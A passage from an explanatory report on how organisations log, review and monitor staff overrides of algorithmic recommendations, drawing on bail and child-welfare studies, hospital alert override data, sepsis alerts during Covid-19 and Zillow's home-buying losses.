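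The two findings are compatible. The tool may have made staff more consistent than they were before, while staff still corrected some of the disparity the tool would have produced alone. A county deciding whether to buy a tool needs the before-and-after comparison, but the simulation matters more if the county is considering removing the staff.

Judges' overrides had the opposite effect in Kentucky. Lee and colleagues describe research by the economist Alex Albright on a reform that gave bail judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges were more likely to replace the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that the gap also widened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. This difference between counties could produce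 a gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, so an organisation has to compare offices as well as check individual records to detect it.

In the bail study, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer too. An employer therefore has to check its own results to know whether human discretion makes its decisions fairer or less fair.

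### Feedback for each decision-maker

A count of overrides would not have identified the better judges, since both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. Counts also vary for reasons unrelated to judgement. In *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), Pokharel, Das and Fowler found that caseworkers in St. Louis homelessness services departed from the usual allocation more often when housing places had just become free, on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers had to reconstruct the usual allocation from past decisions. The mix of cases may also affect the count. In meeting transcripts from Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues' *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), staff disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

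Staff need to know how their decisions turned out. After making a recommendation, screeners in Allegheny County did not learn what happened to the family, and Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the screeners had little opportunity to improve. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct.

Feedback of that kind could do harm if it covered only failures. A judge who heard about each release that went wrong, but never about a person she had detained unnecessarily, could easily learn to detain more people. The weaker judges reacted this way to a single shocking case. A better report would compare her results with those of colleagues who had similar cases, and would include how many people like those she detained caused no trouble after a colleague released them. None of these studies tested whether feedback improves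 overrides, so an organisation that introduces it should measure the effect.

Angelova and colleagues say that the bail study's estimates for single judges are generally too imprecise to be reliable. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone creates a margin of error of about 3 points either side of her result, which is more than the average shortfall of 2.4 points. To narrow the margin to 1 point, she would need about 5,000 releases, which would take 35 years at the same pace.

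The estimates are still informative if the organisation treats them with caution. A judge whose record in the first half of the period suggested that she was 1 point worse than the algorithm was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. The usual way to allow for chance is to move each person's result towards the average, keeping only part of the difference:

*Part kept = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance due to chance)*

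Suppose the true rate of misconduct among the people judges release varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one judge's observed rate is 8 points worse than average. If she has released 100 people, the best estimate is that her true rate is about 2 points worse than average. If she has released 500, the best estimate is about 5 points. That could justify a conversation or some training, but withdrawing her right to override would require much stronger evidence.

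**Missing and disputed outcomes.** The bail method works only if cases reach staff more or less at random and some staff are lenient enough to accept people whom others would refuse, so that those people's outcomes can be observed. If a bank sent its hardest applications to its best loan officer, her results would look worse than all her colleagues'. Assigning routine cases at random would fix this and costs little.

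Child-welfare staff also may not be trying to predict what the tool predicts. The tool estimates outcomes over two years, such as removal from home, whereas a screener may be more concerned about whether a child is safe tonight. When Stapleton and colleagues reran their analysis, the tool went from 4.5 points more accurate than staff to 2 points less accurate, and they no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Before an agency claims that a tool outperforms its staff, it should agree with them on which outcomes matter and check its data.

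Staff may stop overriding recommendations if they know someone is evaluating their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Albright found that recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame if something went wrong.

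Following the algorithm more closely would have improved the average judge's results in the bail study. But pressure to agree would discourage the few judges whose overrides improve results, and in Allegheny County it would have left more of the faulty scores uncorrected. Organisations can reduce the pressure by showing staff their results privately and using those results for training, not for pay or discipline. A screener's record should also include cases where she let a mistaken flag stand and investigators found nothing wrong.

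## Hospital records of recurring overrides

Hospitals have the fullest records of what staff do with a computer's advice. When a doctor orders a drug that a patient may be allergic to, the ordering software shows a warning and logs whether the doctor cancels the order or goes ahead. Researchers have studied such logs since at least 2000. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, logged 51 million alert events in the first half of 2023, although over 90% didn't interrupt anyone.

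Most of these alerts use fixed rules that people wrote, not machine learning. For example, a rule might trigger a warning if a patient takes the heart drug digoxin and has a potassium level below 3.0. Hospitals' methods for recording and reviewing overrides carry over fairly well to newer systems, but their methods for repairing faulty alerts do so less well.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose a doctor dismisses an allergy warning. To learn anything from it later, the hospital needs six pieces of information:

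| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output | Warning about codeine, because the patient's record lists a morphine allergy |
| System version | Allergy rules as edited on 3 March |
| User's role | Junior doctor on a surgical ward |
| Action taken | Kept the codeine but halved the dose |
| Reason | "Had codeine in May, no problems" |
| Later outcome | No reaction in the next 48 hours |

The record should include the version of the rule because rules often change without the doctors knowing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that alerts commonly break after software upgrades, edits to rules or changes to the codes that rules rely on, and that the faults often last a long time. If overrides double in a month, an analyst without the version history can't tell whether doctors are responding differently to the same rule or the rule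 has changed.

Override rates can vary widely between roles, sometimes mainly because staff in those roles see different patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of painkillers such as ibuprofen. Emergency staff overrode 4% of them and rheumatologists 57%. But across all specialties, staff overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken such drugs before and only about 4% of the rest. Rheumatologists may override more warnings because they see more patients who are already on these painkillers.

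Timing also affects whether staff act on an alert. At an English hospital, doctors were less likely to act on reminders to assess the risk of blood clots if the reminders appeared during a ward round. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* attributes this to the doctors' routine of generally doing these assessments in the afternoon. Time stamps in the records would reveal this pattern, and the hospital could then reschedule the reminder.

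The label "overridden" is a poor description of what staff did. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, staff overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reason they chose most often was that they would repeat the measurement, which is a sensible response to a high reading if they did it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that "will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for dismissing a drug alert. They point out that nothing confirmed the doctors then did so.

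Outcomes are harder to record because they come later and appear elsewhere in the patient's file. Software could fill in some of them, for instance by checking whether a doctor who wrote "will monitor" ordered a blood test within two days.

### Comments, lists and visible justifications

An optional comment box is the least demanding way hospitals ask staff for their reasons. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at two US health systems, Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff commented on only 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt, but they still left 623,270 comments in total between January 2019 and June 2022.

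Both systems also put a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face on each alert. Clicking one opens a feedback form that goes straight to the team that maintains the alerts. Staff used the form far less often, with 2,639 written comments in the same period, but it could alert the team to faults quickly. One site had an alert for patients who take a certain type of antidepressant and are due to have an anaesthetic. Someone changed the rule to fire for every adult, to make it easier to take a screenshot for a document, and this version accidentally went live. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours. By then it had fired in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day since the repair.

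The Boston team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments, plus half an hour checking patients' records more closely as needed. It received roughly 450 comments per working day, so an hour allows about eight seconds for each. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, could summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts who didn't know who had written each summary rated GPT-4's as more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and equally accurate. Summaries would save time, but a list of common reasons could leave out a rare comment that reveals a fault.

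Users can also misunderstand what a comment box is for. Rubins and colleagues found comments such as "implant is MRI compatible" on an alert about metal implants, apparently meant for the scanner staff, who never receive them. Other users typed in their passwords. Telling users on screen who will read their comments might prevent some of these mistakes.

Reasons chosen from a fixed list are quicker to record and easier to count, but they are often uninformative. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) studied 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at an Alabama hospital. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, choosing "Interaction noted, will take precautions" for 43% of the overrides and "Chart Review: No action" for 29%. Physicians there told the researchers that they often expect a false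 alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 38% of medication alert overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which shows only who made the decision. They typed their own text 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

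Records based on a list of reasons also miss any reason the list leaves out. The list for the blood-pressure alert had no option for disagreeing with the recommendation, but several users disagreed in their free-text comments. By contrast, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the reasons on hospitals' lists were that the alert was inaccurate. A short list that includes "this alert is wrong", with a comment box, would probably collect more useful answers than a long list of clinical reasons.

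The most demanding method requires a justification that colleagues can see. The doctor has to cancel the order or explain it in the patient's record. If she leaves the explanation blank, the record shows that she gave no justification. This is meant to make her think again and to make a weak reason slightly embarrassing.

This method does change behaviour. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviews a pilot that found no significant effect on antibiotic prescribing and a larger trial by the same group that found one. The larger trial covered 47 primary care practices and looked at infections such as colds, for which antibiotics are useless. Over 18 months, prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without it, so the prompt accounted for a drop of about 7 points.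 A hospital that compared only its own figures before and after would have attributed the full 18-point drop to the prompt.

The effect faded after the prompt was removed. The USC Schaeffer Center reports that a year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6% to 10% in these practices but fallen from 14% to 12% in the control practices. The trial also tested emails comparing doctors with their best-performing colleagues, and the effect of these emails lasted longer.

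Visible justifications are a weaker source of information. Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, collected 560 of them from 50 clinicians in Chicago. The justifications averaged 29 characters, and a typical one was "kidney stone". Clinicians wrote something for 76% of the alerts about opioids but only 21% of those about unnecessary tests in older people. Three physicians who read the justifications couldn't tell whether the decision was appropriate in about two-thirds of cases, and they had to discuss 70% of the entries before agreeing on a rating.

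This kind of prompt also discourages correct overrides. That did little harm in the antibiotic trial because the guideline was clearly right, but an AI system's advice may be wrong in ways nobody has discovered yet. Tired staff will accept the advice if rejecting it takes a written explanation and accepting it takes one click. A deployer should therefore require justifications only where it has good evidence that most overrides are mistakes. It could also ask staff to explain a few randomly chosen acceptances.

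### Finding broken rules from angry comments

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham) noticed that some override comments sounded furious. In response to alerts recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, one doctor had written "He is on beta blocker!" and another "you are stupid". Their patients were already taking a beta blocker, carvedilol, but the software filed it under a different drug class, so the rule didn't recognise it.

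Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then checked systematically whether such comments reveal faults. Of 282 rules that had fired over nearly two years, 120 had at least ten comments. For each of these, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its logic, and as improvable if it had worked as written but didn't account for something important in the patient's record. A second reviewer checked her conclusions.

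They found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. One broken rule was the digoxin warning. When a laboratory couldn't measure a blood sample and entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number, the rule treated the patient as having low potassium. After the repair, the warning fired 474 times a week instead of 977. One of the rules that could be improved prompted doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine even in patients who used it only as eye drops.

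The 75 faulty rules are 27% of the rules that had fired, and the true share is probably higher because nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments. Comments also can't reveal alerts that have stopped appearing, a kind of failure that Wright, Hickman and colleagues found especially hard to detect.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of deciding which rules to look at first:

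1. Divide the number of comments by the number of times the rule fired.
2. Take the share of a rule's comments that contain words or punctuation from a list of signs of frustration.
3. Take the share that a classifier flags as worth investigating. A person first labelled ten comments per rule, and a simple statistical method called naive Bayes learned which words and pairs of words went with each label.

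The last column of this table uses the same measure as the accuracy figures for the courts' risk scores:

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance of ranking a faulty rule higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| Comments per alert | 8 | 0.49 |
| Words of frustration | 16 | 0.72 |
| Classifier | 17 | 0.74 |

Counting comments was no better than chance over the whole list and clearly worse at the top. One likely reason is that many comments have nothing to do with faults. Rubins and colleagues sampled 200 pieces of feedback, and about a third explained an exception for one patient, supplied information or agreed with the alert. Another possible reason is that a broken rule often fires too much, which lowers its comments per alert.

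In a hypothetical case, a good rule fires 1,000 times and a broken rule fires 10,000 times, mostly for the wrong patients. Each gets 100 comments, of which five sound annoyed for the good rule and 60 for the broken one. A team that ranks the rules by comments per firing would look at the good rule first, because its rate is 10% and the broken rule's is 1%. Ranking them by the share of comments that sound annoyed would put the broken rule first, at 60% compared with 5%.

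The test somewhat overstates how well the two better methods work, because the reviewers found the faults by following up suspicious comments. A rule whose fault never annoyed anyone would have counted as sound. Still, a word list takes almost no work, and the classifier took much more but was barely better. Partners dropped the classifier and now sends its alert team a daily email of all the comments, with the cranky ones highlighted.

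A complaint can also be justified when the rule works as intended. At one of the health systems studied by Rubins and colleagues, staff kept objecting to alerts about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because they couldn't see why their patients had triggered them. The team changed each alert to show the risk factors and test results that had triggered it. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians seemed to find them more useful, so a repair may succeed without reducing the number of alerts.

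### The Mayo Clinic's review

Comments help a hospital find faults rule by rule. The Mayo Clinic started instead from the total number of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team reviewed about 1,500 alerts that interrupt hospital staff.

The team first screened the alerts for January to June 2023, excluding the usual warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies. It sorted them by number of overrides, then by hospital, staff role and department. Eleven alerts, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Eight of the eleven stayed steady throughout, and the other three rose sharply.

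Next, the team took the results to an expert panel that already met regularly, made up of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff. The team asked why each alert existed, why people dismissed it and whether it needed work. The panel reviewed the worst alerts in a single session. Of the eight steady ones, it attributed three to poor design and one to a clash with the order in which staff work. The hospital kept the other four to comply with regulations.

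The most frequent alert, which accounted for 13% of all overrides, notified doctors that nobody had verified a patient's list of home medications. Pharmacists and doctors share this job, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. An old diagnosis of depression could trigger it even if the patient was in hospital for something else, and it had no button for arranging the assessment.

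One of the three alerts with rising overrides was unfamiliar to the panel. It warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Its overrides had jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of all overrides, so the team set up two focus groups. A technical group found no errors in the alert's rule and no changes to it during the period. A second group, with clinical staff and managers from the site, explained the increase.

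Around that time, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and staff had to mask only for high-risk patients, such as those with weak immune systems. The alert's logic hadn't changed. The rule had originally been a tool for infection-control administrators, and someone had later extended it to interrupt bedside nurses, who felt that this kind of surveillance wasn't their job. Many of the nurses at the site were also new, and its patients were more complex than those elsewhere.

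The team recommended showing the alert only to infection-control administrators, in a list that doesn't interrupt their work. Al Wahsh and colleagues write that their approach improved the alerts' overall performance, but they report no override rates from after the redesign and nothing about infections, so the case doesn't show that the remedy worked. It is good evidence about how to find the cause of a jump in overrides, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the end of masking caused this one. Staff turnover at the site could also have contributed.

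Mayo's committee used to ask for a report on each new alert within a few months of launch. After that, it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues conclude that every alert needs a continuing owner in the department that uses it. A panel of 30 people can't be expected to remember 1,500 alerts, but an owner of the isolation alert might have asked, before the masking rules changed, how the change would affect it.

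Committees still have a role, because an owner may be reluctant to retire her own alert and can't see how it overlaps with others. Poly and colleagues recommend that committees include doctors, pharmacists, IT specialists and quality managers, and review alerts periodically. Liu and colleagues mention Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt in which staff and experts took alerts through a ten-step review and cut unnecessary alert firings by 15%.

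### What a high override rate means

A committee that sees a 95% override rate still has to work out whether the alert is bad, the staff are tired or the hospital keeps the alert only for compliance. Consider two alerts that each appear 1,000 times, and assume that staff are right whenever they accept one:

| | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Correctly dismissed | 940 | 650 |
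| Wrongly dismissed | 10 | 300 |
| Share of useful alerts that staff followed | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |

Staff are handling the first alert well, and the hospital should make it fire less often. They are missing six out of seven useful warnings from the second alert, so switching it off because of its override rate would be a mistake.

To fill in such a table, someone has to judge a sample of overrides against patients' records. The studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues did this, usually with pharmacists or physicians applying written criteria, and found very different results for different types of alert:

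| Type of drug alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, across studies |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 84% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Patient's kidney function | 12% to 88% |
| Patient's age (geriatric alerts) | 14% to 57% |

These ranges come from the review's study-by-study listing, and its summary gives different figures for some. The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different rules and reviewers use different criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but they could all have been too lenient if they took a doctor's promise to monitor at face value.

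The judgements do seem to be related to harm. In one intensive-care study in the review, patients had actual or potential harm from a drug after 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Hospitals could therefore start by cutting back allergy alerts, and look more closely at why staff dismiss warnings about kidney function.

Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital in their Alabama data could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts. Only 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, while the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

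They acknowledge that prescribers may instead be dismissing nearly every alert out of habit. Staff overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, so severity made almost no difference. If the earlier doctor also dismissed the warning without reading it, the earlier dose shows only that the patient received the drug. The hospital should record the outcome so that it can check that the patient had no reaction before it suppresses the alert.

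This habit is part of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts stop thinking about each one and dismiss useful ones along with the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported bigger lapses in attention, and overrode more, than those who got fewer than ten. The busiest nurses may also have had the sickest patients, so the number of alerts may not be the only cause. Staff may have learned to ignore the 350 useful firings of the second alert in the table above because the other 650 were needless. If so, both the rule and the staff need attention.

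Alerts kept for compliance add to this load. About half of Mayo's interruptions involved regulatory requirements. The owners of these alerts may not mind a high override rate so long as the hospital can prove that it reminded people, but the interruptions leave staff with less attention for other alerts. An owner could at least check whether the regulation requires an interruption or whether a line on a checklist would be enough.

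### From fixed rules to machine learning

Hospitals are adding predictive models to these older alerts. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* describes the spread of models that estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or death, and warns that staff already tired of alerts may ignore them too. The record, the comment box, the committee and the named owner all suit such models. The lesson of the masking case also applies, because a model can become a nuisance when the practice around it changes.

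Data faults affect machine learning models as well as rules. A model that receives the word "hemolyzed" instead of a number may produce a plausible but wrong score, and a drug category that omits carvedilol will cause errors in a model as easily as in a rule. For machine learning, the "output" in the record should therefore include the score, the threshold and the data the model received.

Aaron and colleagues could call a rule broken after one alert that contradicted its logic, but a model has no written logic to contradict, so a single alert can't be judged the same way. Suppose a model flags patients who, on average, have a 25% risk of sepsis. If it is working perfectly, about 75 of every 100 alerts will be for patients without sepsis, and a doctor who comments "not septic" on each of those will be right. The comments become a reason for concern only if far more patients than expected,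 say 95 of the 100, turn out not to have sepsis. Reviewers therefore have to collect outcomes for many patients, and use statistics to work out how many they need.

Low response rates are equally hard to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* mentions a study of 362 early-warning alerts for sepsis, in which 30% of nurses and 9% of physicians and other providers said the alert had changed what they did. The 9% figure might be reasonable if most alerts are false alarms, or the alerts may have arrived after providers had already started treatment.

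Predictive models are also harder to repair than rule-based alerts. When one of the two health systems studied by Rubins and colleagues added carvedilol to the drug list behind an alert for heart surgery, the alert fired 97% less often and no other rule's logic changed. A model's owner can correct its inputs, move the threshold or send the alerts to someone else, but a retrained model has to be tested again on cases it used to get right. In 2022, Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because neither health system had yet given staff an equivalent way to comment on them.

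Some new systems combine the two approaches. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the plan for a randomised trial in which a model identifies patients at elevated risk of overdose. Fixed rules then prompt their doctors for a visible justification in certain situations, such as a first opioid prescription or a high dose. The trial should show whether such prompts make prescribing safer when a model chooses the patients. The justifications may reveal little about the model, because doctors will probably explain the prescription without mentioning the risk score.

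Small studies have found it feasible to train a model on the override log so that it learns which alerts each doctor dismisses and stops showing them. But a model trained on the Alabama log would hide nearly every allergy warning, including those about anaphylaxis, because doctors dismissed nearly all of them. Hospitals should instead train the model on overrides that a pharmacist has checked, or on what happened to the patients.

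## Monitoring when markets, rules or systems change

A system can stop suiting the conditions it is used in even if nobody alters it, as Mayo's isolation alert did when the masking rules changed. An organisation that relies on complaints will often discover such a mismatch late, so it helps to know in advance which changes to watch for and who will act on them.

### Four kinds of change

Take a bank whose software recommends approving or refusing loans. The recommendations could stop being suitable for four reasons:

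| Trigger | Example | How the bank finds out | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in data or markets | Interest rates rise, and borrowers who used to be safe miss payments | Overrides, missed payments or unusual applications | The system's owner, with the analysts who test it |
| New law or contract | A law bans the use of postcodes in lending | Legal staff, usually well ahead | The compliance officer |
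| Change in internal policy | The bank wants more first-time buyers | The managers who set the policy already know | Those managers, together with the owner |
| Provider's update | A new version scores self-employed people differently | A notice from the provider, or a sudden jump in results | The owner, who accepts or delays the update |

New laws and policies take effect on a set date, so the bank can run old applications through the changed rules beforehand. It shouldn't rely on overrides to reveal the problem, because staff who haven't heard of the new law will keep accepting recommendations that have become illegal. Unlike market shifts, system updates also have a date, but the bank may not learn of one unless its contract requires the provider to report it.

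Providers and deployers each have only part of the information they need. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and the system's stability, and hospitals responsible for checking that the tool is safe in their clinical work. It also warns that data held separately by each organisation may hinder this monitoring. For example, a developer may notice a change in the kind of patients arriving without knowing that doctors have started to reject the output, while the hospital knows about the rejections but not their cause.

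*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator included a plan for surveillance after launch. The share of tools that go unmonitored could be lower than this suggests, because a hospital might monitor a tool that came without a plan. But the paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

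### Limits for the override rate

The override rate is cheap to monitor because the software already logs it. It varies from week to week by chance, so the organisation needs to know how much variation is normal. A common rule, taken from factory quality control, is to investigate any week more than three standard errors from the usual rate:

*Limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

Here *p* is the usual override rate and *n* is the number of decisions in the week. Suppose staff at the bank usually override 8% of recommendations and handle 500 a week:

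1. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500), or about 1.21 percentage points.
2. Three standard errors are about 3.6 points.
3. The limits are therefore about 4.4% and 11.6%, or 22 to 58 overrides a week.

A week at 14%, or 70 overrides, needs a review. The software may have got worse, the applicants may have changed, or a new team may be rejecting good recommendations. A week at 2%, or 10 overrides, is just as unusual and also needs a review. The system may have improved or staff may have stopped checking its recommendations, and reviewers can't tell which from the rate alone.

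The formula assumes that each decision has the same chance of an override and that one override doesn't make another more likely. Both assumptions often fail in practice, for instance when one strict reviewer handles a large batch. If the weekly rate has twice the variance the formula predicts, the limits widen to about 2.9% and 13.1%. A bank with a year of records can check this by comparing the actual spread of its weekly rates with the spread the formula predicts. It also has to choose a starting period when somebody had confirmed that the system and the overrides were sound, or it may treat a bad year as normal.

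The limits also widen when there are fewer decisions. With 100 a week, the upper limit rises to about 16% and the lower one falls below zero, so even a week with no overrides wouldn't trigger a review. A small office would do better to combine several weeks of data.

If the assumptions hold, a stable system will cross a limit by chance about once every 370 weeks. That is tolerable for one system, but a bank monitoring 50 of them would get a false alarm roughly every seven weeks.

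The weekly limits often miss slow changes. If the true rate crept up to 10%, the rate measured in any one week would have only about a one-in-ten chance of crossing the upper limit. Pooling four weeks narrows the limits to roughly 6.2% and 9.8%, which would catch the same change about 60% of the time. The bank could use the weekly chart to detect sudden failures and a four-week chart to detect drift.

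### Why the rate needs a second check

An override rate can stay at 8% while the results get much worse. Suppose the software makes 40 mistakes in 500 recommendations one week, and staff reverse 30 of them along with 10 correct recommendations. In a later week it makes 80 mistakes in 500, but staff still reverse only 30 of them, plus 10 correct recommendations. Staff override 40 recommendations in each week, but the number of mistakes they miss rises from 10 to 50.

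A random audit would pick up the rise in mistakes. If a second person checked 50 of the 460 accepted recommendations each week, she would expect to find about one mistake before the change and five after it. She should also check some overrides, since staff may have begun to reject good recommendations. The sample has to be random because staff tend to refer cases that already look odd to them.

Audits depend on the auditor's judgement, so the bank also needs to track outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid. Outcomes are more objective, but they arrive late and don't exist for refused applicants. The three checks make up for most of each other's weaknesses, because override data is available within days, audit results within weeks and repayment records within months or years.

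Dolin and colleagues want organisations to test separately for changes in the data and for a loss of performance, using methods that need few checked cases. Separate tests are useful because either problem can occur without the other. A bank may get many more young applicants and still assess them accurately. It may also assess applicants less accurately because they have become less able to repay, even though their applications look the same as before.

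### Sepsis alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic

The pandemic tested this kind of monitoring on a large scale. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system that flags patients who may have sepsis. They lined up the records of 24 hospitals in four health systems by the week of each one's first Covid-19 case:

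| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to three weeks after, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had said there were too many.

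The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many of their healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to about 14%. The further rise to 21% must have come from additional alerts, either because patients were sicker than usual or because the model was flagging them wrongly.

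Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study can't show whether the extra alerts were correct. They mention that a change in the mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but also that correct alerts can overwhelm a busy ward. Covid-19 often causes sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found such sepsis in 28.2% of the hospital stays of patients who tested positive at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct but still of limited use, since hospitals had built their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

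Nobody can tell from these figures whether Michigan's decision helped patients by sparing nurses the distraction or harmed some by delaying treatment. But the hospital acted on staff reports within weeks, before anyone could have finished a study of the system's accuracy.

A chart might have given slightly earlier notice. For the nine weeks up to and including that of the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A week later it was 10.6%, while the number of alerts was still normal. A team that charted only the number would have seen nothing, because falling patient numbers hid the change. (A single hospital's figures would be noisier than the total for 24, so its own chart might have taken longer.)

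### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It had to predict each home's sale price some months ahead. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about 25% of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed unpredictable home prices.

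Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow was therefore buying about three homes for each one whose resale price it learned, and by the time poor results came in, it already owned thousands more homes bought at similar prices.

According to court documents, people had deliberately raised the prices, though the episode is often described as an algorithm failing to keep up with the market. The parties agree on some of the facts. In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the company says it made adjustments when home prices were rising unusually fast, to avoid offering sellers too little. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, the adjustments pushed its purchase prices above later resale prices.

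Investors who sued Zillow, however, allege that it made the adjustments to buy more homes. According to their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which draws on press reports and anonymous former employees, Zillow was behind on its target for buying homes and trailed a competitor, so in spring 2021 it began "Project Ketchup", a plan to catch up by paying more. One former employee said that add-ons to the calculated prices raised offers by an average of 7 to 8% by July.

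The complaint also cites a former pricing analyst who said he could change other values in his pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on, which the system fixed. He recalled pricing one home at $800,000 and the system adding $75,000. He said about 10% of offers carried an add-on at first and 90% did by September. When analysts complained in a chat channel, the machine-learning team insisted that the system was working properly. *The Wall Street Journal*, which the complaint quotes, also reported that the company routinely overruled analysts, though its sources may include some of the same people.

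The former employees disagree about what the add-ons were. The analyst believed they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, which would mean that the analysts couldn't correct a model. Another said that Zillow had left its algorithms alone and put the increases on top, which would mean that managers had overridden both the model and the analysts.

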